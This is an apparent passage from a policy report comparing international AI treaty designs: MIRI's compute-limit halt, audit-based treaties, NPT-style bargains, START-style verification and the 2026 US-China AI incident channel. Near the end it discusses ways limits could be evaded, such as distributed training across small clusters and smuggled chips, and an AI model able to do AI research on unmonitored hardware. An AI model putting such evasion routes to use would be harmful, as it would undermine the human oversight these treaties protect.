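These figures assume that a new method helps small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. Even so, they show that the limit's lifetime depends more on the pace of research than on the exact number in the treaty. If the parties lowered the ban's threshold tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, they would gain only about two years at the threefold rate.

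Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Capabilities also rise when developers use more compute, so the finding does not directly measure improvement in methods. Still, threefold progress is not a safe assumption for a drafter.

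Parties could lower the limits every year to keep up with algorithmic progress, but the cluster limit would have to fall too. After three years of threefold annual progress, the limit on unregistered hardware would have to drop from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one. Inspectors would soon have to monitor personal computers, which MIRI considers wrong even if it were possible. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

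### A cap from 2023 and a treaty that depends on audits

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023) proposed a treaty limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. A single H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second reaches 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, so the rules would have covered many university projects.

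The cap was also stricter on existing models than MIRI's draft is. It would have banned possessing and using systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as developing them. GPT-4, which was already on sale, was trained with more than ten times that much, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. MIRI's draft lets people keep such models, which makes the draft easier for the public to accept but leaves more capable systems in circulation.

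Miotti proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, rather than that they ban research. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a limit that was right after one meeting would be three times too high just before the next, a year later. At the same rate, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI chose two years after Miotti's proposal allowed a model that would have needed about nine times as much compute in 2023.

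*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would require developers to accept audits above a compute threshold. The AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine each model at intervals during its development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

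Testing each model above the threshold would spare many harmless models that a fixed ban would stop, but the tests do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They nevertheless propose that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk. If the institutes applied this standard strictly, they might have to stop every model above the threshold, and the treaty would become a halt. If they accepted weaker evidence, they might approve a dangerous model.

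National institutes would also have mixed motives. Tests that need deep access to a model may be possible only in its home country, so an American institute would decide whether an American company must stop while a Chinese competitor continued. It would be tempted to be lenient, and so would a Chinese institute judging a Chinese company. The treaty would have states recognise each other's results, but they would have little reason to trust those results unless they could repeat the tests.

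A pause may also come too late, because an audit halfway through a training run could find a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett points out that developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, so deleting it would not reassure other states. MIRI's fixed ban avoids this problem if the limit is low enough, but it also forbids models that would have passed any test.

The conditional treaty also covers fewer dangers than a general halt. It is mainly meant to prevent loss of control and misuse. Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind it, says that mass unemployment and extreme inequality have so far been outside the treaty's scope. A general halt would delay those problems too, whatever the audits found.

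### What the clauses would do to the six values

If both powers complied, MIRI's limits would greatly improve security by stopping the largest training runs and giving researchers time to study how to control AI. The period before the ban would be more dangerous. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and a slow ratification would give them time to do so.

Article VIII would weaken openness most. It would bar parties from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research. A professor who explained a prohibited training method to students could therefore put the state in breach, and the state would have to penalise the professor. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many of the company researchers would have to change their work, and many conference attendees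 would need to ask whether theirs was still legal.

MIRI's proposed treaty does not define which research it would ban, because a technical body would set and revise the definition. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how governments could check compliance with such a ban but leaves open what it should cover. A state that signed now would accept a restriction on speech without knowing its extent. MIRI cites as precedent the American rule that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. It is still unsettled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have tested it.

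The limits would also delay benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposed limits are meant to end eventually for this reason. MIRI's exceptions would protect a model designed to detect cancer, but not the medical uses that people might have found for a better general model. The ban on more efficient AI chips would make even permitted services use more electricity than necessary.

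Whoever can change the limits holds most of the power in this agreement. The Director-General of the technical body can change them alone if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The United States and China can each veto changes on the council, which protects both from decisions they oppose. But vetoing an update also weakens the rules, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a government that wanted more capable AI could get it by vetoing each reduction in the limits.

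*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the decision to a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the parties elect the other ten with regional balance in mind. A majority of the members voting can change the limits, and the quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough. No member could veto a change, and smaller states would have a voice. The United States and China would probably not accept this arrangement, because the other members could outvote both of them on a matter they consider vital to their security.

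MIRI's later draft is therefore more realistic, but less accountable and less fair. A laboratory in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but Brazil would have no vote on the rules they applied. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The limit would also preserve the advantage of companies that trained their models before it took effect. A state without a frontier model could not build one, although it could use open-weight models from elsewhere.

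Inspectors may look at the training data for a monitored run, which could include medical or bank records. The draft protects privacy here through supervised access, logs and a rule against taking data away. Its intrusions on researchers' privacy are harder to defend. They could include interviews by American and Chinese officials and checks on where a person works, even for people in related fields who have done nothing wrong. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews, but this does little to protect someone who fears that government.

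### Objections and MIRI's replies

Many critics doubt that states would ever accept such terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, and that joint research on safety might succeed even if other efforts fail. MIRI agrees that the political will does not exist now, but expects it to appear once leaders understand the danger. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as declarations and information sharing. Joint safety research is easier to agree on, but it would not stop a race, and its findings might come too late for developers who had already moved beyond them.

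Another objection is that the halt would slow the safety research meant to end it. Some safety researchers want developers to build models as capable as people can still control, then use them to study safety. They argue that researchers would learn more from experiments on strong systems than from extra years with weak ones. MIRI replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that systems strong enough to solve them may be too dangerous to use. Neither side has decisive evidence. A drafter could accommodate both views by widening the existing exception for safety evaluations, but each extra model trained under it would be another that someone could steal.

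MIRI argues that the parties could not wait and stop later, because nobody can say in advance at what size a model becomes dangerous, and a halt must come before someone trains a dangerous one. After that, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. This is a strong argument for acting early if the danger is real, but it doesn't establish how early, and a state that stopped ten years too soon would lose the benefits it could have had in that time.

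MIRI thinks the parties should prepare for a halt lasting decades, since five years might not be enough to solve the technical problems. But governments change, and a later one could leave the agreement or cheat. The draft makes this easier by allowing chips to remain in use. On the assumptions in the table, a party that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about five months. MIRI considered destroying the chips, which might extend that time to a decade or more, but judged that the benefits of existing AI were worth the risk.

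Some critics fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. MIRI accepts that it could, and suggests narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. It argues that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This argument is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty. If it is far away, citizens would live under surveillance for years before they needed the protection.

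### Signs that a limit is failing

A limit on training can fail even if every party obeys it. The technical body could detect this by comparing new models with old ones under Article XIII. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP performed as well as a 10²⁴ FLOP model from the year the agreement began, training methods would have become ten times more efficient. This would mean that the restrictions on research were too weak and the limits on training too high.

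A limit also weakens if developers learn to train one large model across many small clusters. Each cluster could stay below 16 H100-equivalents while the whole run broke the ban. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this kind of training. The draft prohibits networks of clusters whose combined size exceeds the permitted size, but inspectors would first have to find them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if the permitted size then had to fall, finding hidden chips would become impractical before other controls did, since a small facility looks like any other building.

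Unregistered chips are another warning sign. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of them in one place would be enough to break the ban within a month. Inspectors should therefore pay attention to the number of missing chips, because even if 99 percent of the world's chips were registered, the rest could be enough for a forbidden run.

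The most serious sign would be a model that could do AI research by itself. The draft restricts human researchers because they are few and states can track them. A model could do the same work on any suitable computer, and could make training more efficient without a large training run. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models probably could not do this, but AI companies are now racing to automate their research. Any party negotiating today would need to retest that judgement before allowing unrestricted use of existing models.

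The cluster limit would do little against such a model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the largest open-weight models take up about 1,000, so a dangerous model of that size could run on hardware that the agreement leaves unregistered. Barnett thinks that developing such a model, like algorithmic progress, would be almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could repair a failure in chip monitoring. He also doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in advance. A drafter should therefore require the council to meet as soon as tests show that a model can do a substantial part of AI research, even if its training broke no limit.

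## Choosing a non-proliferation bargain with inspections and shared benefits

Unlike a halt, which sets one limit for every state, a non-proliferation bargain lets states that already have a dangerous technology keep it, while the others agree not to acquire it. In return, the others get help with peaceful uses and a promise that the states that have it will work towards giving up their own weapons. Most AI proposals of this kind borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

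### What each side gave in the nuclear treaty

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN's disarmament office publishes it, has eleven articles. Five of them make up the exchange:

- Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons may not transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever" or help a state without them to build them.
- Under Article II, the other states may not receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.
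- Under Article III, the states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection system by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. No party may supply them with nuclear material, or with equipment designed to process it, unless the material will be under safeguards.
- Under Article IV, all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to help others must do so.
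- Under Article VI, every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states qualified. The cutoff was a year and a half before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could enter the privileged group by rushing a test. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* puts membership at 191, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

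The treaty is much more precise about the duties of states without nuclear weapons than about disarmament. Original members without these weapons had to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring them into effect within 18 months of starting negotiations. Article VI sets no deadline for ending the arms race beyond "an early date" and provides no inspectors to check on progress.

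Article III of the NPT requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. This works well at declared sites but badly against a secret programme elsewhere. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which the NPT doesn't oblige states to accept, addresses that weakness. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear work, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material, and inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice.

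If inspectors find a problem, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency itself cannot punish anyone. In Iran's case, the Board reported the country to the Council, the Council approved sanctions, and the sanctions led to a deal in which Iran accepted extensive inspections and a smaller nuclear programme. That deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018.

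The last step no longer works as it did. In April 2026, at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, a questioner pointed out that no sanctions resolution on Iran or North Korea had passed since 2017. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, answered that the old consensus was gone, perhaps for a long time. By September the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. Grossi said in Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* that, apart from one inspection in June, they had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months.

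Under an AI treaty that relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement, inspectors could report a violation by the United States or China. But both countries have vetoes, so the violator could block the Council from acting.

One advantage of international inspectors is that a state may admit them when it would refuse a rival's. Grossi said at the same event that Iran would never admit American inspectors, while all sides agreed that the IAEA should monitor any new deal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, puts American and Chinese inspectors at the site of every monitored training run. A third state might accept a neutral agency's staff much more readily.

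### The same articles applied to AI

| NPT article | Nuclear duty | Possible AI duty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Armed states do not transfer weapons. | Leading AI states do not transfer the weights (trained parameters) of dangerous models. |
| II | Other states do not acquire weapons. | Other states do not train, buy or steal such models. |
| III, inspection | Other states accept safeguards. | Other states register large data centres and admit inspectors. |
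| III, supply | Suppliers sell nuclear material only under safeguards. | Suppliers sell AI chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit. |
| IV | All may use nuclear energy peacefully, with help. | All may use models that pass safety tests, with help. |
| VI | All negotiate on disarmament. | Leading states negotiate limits on their own most capable models. |

Chips and model weights belong in separate categories because they carry different risks. The NPT bans the transfer of nuclear weapons but allows the transfer of uranium under inspection. A dangerous model's weights are like the weapon because the recipient can copy them and the supplier cannot get them back. Chips are closer to uranium because they have many harmless uses, inspectors can count them, and a supplier can refuse the next shipment.

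Drafters would struggle to say who belongs to which group. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion, but no comparable event marks when a country becomes a leading AI state, and the developers are mostly companies. A treaty could name the states where someone had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date. As in the NPT, the date should already have passed when negotiators agree on it, because a future date would give every ambitious government a reason to start a large training run.

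Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the part least suited to AI. It does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, so a literal copy would send inspectors to a data centre in Kenya but not to the largest American and Chinese laboratories. An AI agreement should cover those laboratories too, because if developers could lose control of an advanced system, the accident would most likely happen in a leading laboratory. Exempting them might make sense if the only danger were misuse by newcomers. Including them would make the agreement stricter for the leading states than the nuclear treaty is.

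The nuclear bargain also depends on being able to separate the benefit from the danger. A power plant can run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb. With AI, the same model that helps a chemist design medicines may also help someone else design a poison. Remote access is a partial solution. A hospital in Ghana can use a model that runs in a foreign data centre without anyone in Ghana holding the weights. The operator can then refuse dangerous requests, but it also sees what the hospital asks.

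### Three ways to organise the bargain

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary, but according to Wasil they generally describe one institution that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI globally. In some versions it would also track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil adds the less familiar task of running an emergency centre like the IAEA's, so that states can share information and ask for help in a crisis. He also doubts that the conditions for creating such an institution exist. States founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings of Japan had shown everyone the danger, whereas in 2024 experts still disagreed about whether and when AI would pose a comparable threat.

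*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with a club of states instead of a universal agency. The United States and its allies would lead, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk models and the means to build them away from non-members. The commitments support each other because shared benefits give states a reason to accept regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those who regulate.

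O'Keefe thinks governments would not let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. In his plan, the central organisation writes standards and each member puts them into its own law. Experts from the organisation and other members then check the results, and a state that fails can lose its membership and, with it, access to frontier hardware and software. This protects sovereignty better than MIRI's draft. But it relies on governments to be strict with their own companies, and O'Keefe concedes that they may be lenient or may build frontier systems themselves.

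The club's power comes from the chip supply chain. In 2024 the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of its value, and a single Dutch company made the lithography machines that advanced chips require. O'Keefe warns that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the club. Admitting China would solve that problem, but the club could then hardly threaten to cut China off from a supply chain it no longer needed.

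The third design divides the IAEA's work between two of the four possible bodies described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it. Of the other two bodies, one would build scientific consensus and the other would do safety research.

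Separating the inspectors from the distributors could weaken states' incentive to take part. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to AI could give states a reason to join a governance regime. That works only if a state that expels the inspectors also loses access, so the two bodies would need a rule linking their decisions. The advantage of separation is that a poor country's hospitals would not lose a useful model whenever its government had a minor dispute with an inspector.

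Politicians have so far offered less detail. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, called in September 2026 for AI rules like those on nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she also argued that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future and should cooperate instead of competing. António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November that he wanted a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said nuclear energy was among the technologies that earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

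Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is more sceptical. In an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said that AI was too complex for anyone to lump Russian, Chinese and American developments together and pretend to govern them. He preferred common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies. Grossi is also running for UN Secretary-General and came second in the latest straw poll, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). His objection is stronger against an agency that tries to follow every algorithm than against one that inspects large data centres, which are far fewer and easier to find.

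### Benefits that a state cannot take and leave

States will want to know what they would receive. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes cheaper access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants the receiving states to help design the package from the start, partly because some in the Global South think that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims. Ho and colleagues add that poor internet access, too little computing power and too few people trained in machine learning can keep some groups from benefiting fully.

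The form of the benefit affects whether a state stays in the agreement. Suppose a state would gain 20 by leaving and building its own frontier model. If its benefits come as remote access worth 4 a year and it expects ten more years of them, it would lose 40 by leaving, so it stays. If the leaders instead deliver chips and model weights worth 40 on the first day, it can leave on the second day, keep them, and still gain the 20. O'Keefe warns of this kind of defection.

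Remote access has the opposite weakness, because the supplier can withdraw it. If the state in this example thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the supplier will cut it off for unrelated reasons, the ten years of access are worth about 23. At 15 percent they are worth about 18, which is less than the gain from leaving. A supplier that uses access as leverage in trade disputes therefore gives its partners a reason to build their own models.

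Two parts of the nuclear system could help. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel that a state can draw on if its normal supply fails. An AI agency could likewise hold a reserve of computing capacity for members, so that no single government decided who was cut off. Article V of the NPT covers the peaceful use of nuclear explosions, an idea that states later abandoned, and requires that the price charged to other states exclude the cost of research and development. A similar rule for AI would let poorer members pay only what it costs to run a model, although developers would object that someone has to pay for the training.

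Shared benefits can also serve mainly to keep other countries dependent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States promote access to AI applications partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It also recommends safeguards for data centres in the Gulf so that the host states do not overtake the United States. A receiving state may still find such an offer worthwhile, but it should recognise that the offer is designed to keep it behind the United States.

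In January 2025 the United States tried to impose a similar order without a treaty. A rule on advanced chips and model weights divided countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes that could not buy the chips, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Critics called the system unrealistic and unenforceable, according to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, and by May a new administration was planning to repeal it. The countries in the middle group had not consented to the limits and had no right to anything in return. A treaty could give them a vote on the limits and a right to share in the benefits, and it would be harder for one government to drop.

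### Why a ban on transfer has to cover open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights transfers them to everyone at once. An AI version of Article I would achieve little if it stopped a company from sending a dangerous model's weights to one foreign laboratory but let it post them on a public website.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. He used benchmark scores, which do not measure dangerous abilities directly, so the gap for a particular danger could be longer or shorter. Still, if testers found that a closed model could help to make a weapon, the parties might have only about three months to act before anyone could download a similar model. By contrast, the NPT gave an original member up to two years to bring its safeguards agreement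 into force.

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese, while the best American one was about six months behind. If only the United States and its allies restricted open release, the three-month gap would not widen. A transfer ban therefore needs China as a party, even if the rest of the bargain could start without it.

Open models also reduce the reward for joining. If a government can download a free model that is three months behind the frontier, official access to the frontier gives it only a three-month advantage. The agreement would have to offer more than access to frontier models, such as computing capacity or engineers, or block access to the free ones.

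Closing off access to open-weight models would take away something poorer states already have. A university in Nairobi can study an open-weight model, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own machines, where patients' records can stay on site and no foreign government can switch the model off. If the treaty replaced that model with remote access, the university would depend on a foreign operator that could log its work and change the model without asking.

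For this reason the ban should be as narrow as the tests allow. O'Keefe would exempt models without dangerous capabilities from the agreement and extend export controls to the weights of models known to pose a large risk. Developers could then keep publishing most models after testing. But tests cannot yet establish that a model is safe, and users can remove safeguards from a downloaded copy or train it further. Testers would have to judge what a skilled person could turn the model into, and in doubtful cases they would probably refuse to approve publication.

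Even a perfect ban on transfer would only delay the spread of a given capability. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. More states, and eventually small groups, could then train it themselves. The delay would still help if governments used it to prepare defences, for example against AI-designed pathogens or attacks on power grids.

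### Inspection is part of the price

The nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia finalised on 17 July 2026 shows how suppliers bargain over inspectors. It offers the Saudis a way to acquire enrichment technology, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and does not require them to accept the Additional Protocol on inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) criticises both terms and urges Congress to block or amend the deal. About ten years earlier, the association's chair, Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official, told the Saudis that they would have to accept the protocol. That demand kept negotiations from starting, and the Saudis held out until they got an agreement without it.

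A government may have good reasons to make such a sale. It may want influence over the buyer, or fear that a rival will sell instead. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* describes how commercial interests from both superpowers competed to sell nuclear power technology during the Cold War. Chip suppliers could compete in the same way. If an American supplier insists on inspectors and a Chinese one does not, a buyer who dislikes inspectors will choose the Chinese chips, and the American company will ask its government to relax the rule.

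Article III of the NPT forbids every party to supply nuclear material without safeguards, but it leaves stronger inspections optional, so suppliers can compete for buyers by not requiring them. An AI treaty should itself specify how much access inspectors must have before any party may sell a large number of chips, so that the same inspections apply whoever the seller is.

### The complaint about two classes of state

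Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the armed states have not kept their side of the bargain. The non-armed states accepted inspections by fixed dates, but more than half a century later all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. American and Russian stockpiles are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but New START, the last treaty that limited them, expired in February 2026. The armed states can make a respectable legal case that Article VI requires them only to negotiate in good faith, though on that reading the article demands little of them.

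A better defence of the treaty is that a state that gave up nuclear weapons also gained neighbours who gave them up. Without the treaty, it might have faced several regional nuclear powers as well as the original five. The matched comparison of members and non-members suggests that the treaty reduced the number of weapons programmes. An unequal treaty could therefore leave even the states it disadvantages safer than they would have been without one. This seems right for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't justify the nuclear-armed states ignoring Article VI.

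The answer is less convincing for AI, because the excluded states would give up more than they do under the NPT and get less security in return. A country without the best AI could become much poorer relative to others, which is not true of a country without nuclear weapons. O'Keefe expects the first countries to develop advanced AI to take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. The excluded states would also remain exposed to an accident in a leading laboratory, which their own restraint would not prevent.

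The right to benefits would be their main compensation, and it should be enforceable. Article IV of the NPT promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, but sets no quantity and names no body to hear states' complaints. An AI treaty could specify a minimum amount of computing capacity for each member and let an independent panel hear complaints. The panel could also hear appeals from developers who believed that testers had wrongly forbidden a model's release. These steps would make the arrangement more accountable without requiring the leading states to share dangerous weights.

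The AI version of Article VI could also be firmer than the original. It could set a date by which the leading states must open their own largest data centres to inspectors, and suspend some of the other members' duties if the leading states miss it. The leading states would resist such a clause, but they need the cooperation of every country where someone could build a large data centre. This gives the other states more to bargain with than they had in 1968.

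## Choosing limits and warning channels between rival powers

A halt or a non-proliferation bargain needs many states to take part. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union made narrower agreements that needed only two. Some capped the weapons on both sides and let each government inspect the other's. Others gave the two governments a way to talk in a crisis, or set rules to keep their warships from colliding, without limiting weapons. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a warning channel for AI, but they have not agreed on any limits.

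### How START counted weapons

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, capped long-range nuclear weapons at the same number for each side.

| | START (signed 1991) | New START (signed 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| How a missile counted | A fixed number of warheads for its type | The number of warheads actually on it |
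| How a bomber counted | One warhead, or more if it carried long-range cruise missiles | One warhead |

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries. START therefore counted every Soviet SS-18 missile as ten warheads, even if it carried fewer, so the Americans only had to count missiles. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but required closer inspection.

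Counting rules can also be deliberately inaccurate. New START counted each B-52 bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. The two sides accepted this because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side had to notify the other when it moved one of these weapons. By early 2023 the two governments had exchanged about 25,000 notifications.

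Inspectors then checked the lists in up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. Covers hid the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. This eased the transparency-security trade-off, because each side learned the number it needed and little else.

Checking one missile at a time can deter cheating because the chance of detection grows with each visit. If one missile in ten secretly carries an extra warhead, a single visit has a 10 percent chance of finding one, ten visits have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and thirty visits have a 96 percent chance. This assumes that the inspectors freely choose which missile to check and that the hosts cannot remove the extra warhead in time.

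An AI treaty could use a counting rule, as START did when it counted ten warheads on every SS-18 missile, however many the missile carried. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The treaty could count all of this as training, whatever the chips were doing, so inspectors would not need to read anyone's data. But a company that used most of its chips to answer customers' questions would use up its country's training allowance on computation that wasn't training.

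### How the superpowers avoided accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. The "hotline" was a teletype rather than a telephone, so each leader had an exact text to translate and time to think before replying.

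The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were there, since Soviet ships in the area could have mistaken them for the start of an attack.

A hotline helps only once something has gone wrong. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement aimed to make dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships rarer. The ships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other, to signal before dangerous manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss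 incidents.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or stop the two sides from spying on each other, which probably made it easier to accept. It also did not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as one in 1988 when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

An AI agreement of this kind would set rules of conduct for AI agents, systems that act on computers with little supervision. It could, for example, bar each government from letting them probe the other's nuclear command networks. The 2026 talks between the United States and China have so far focused on warnings after an incident.

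### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The talks began at a summit in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States at first made no matching announcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did speak of a protocol to keep the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups. Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

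China has its own reason to want warnings. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that American firms will develop powerful AI for cyberattacks and deny China access to it, leaving Chinese telecommunications and infrastructure exposed. The piece adds that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably seek both limits and faster progress.

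On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results the next day. Both governments also agreed to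 speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but Xinhua's account used "artificial intelligence" throughout. A drafter should settle the term early, because "superintelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning. A government that wanted to hide an accident could argue that the model involved was not intelligent enough to be covered.

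The September agreement seems to have been in principle only. On 3 October, Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, still described the warning system as something the United States would propose.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each country would also have a direct way to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

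Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

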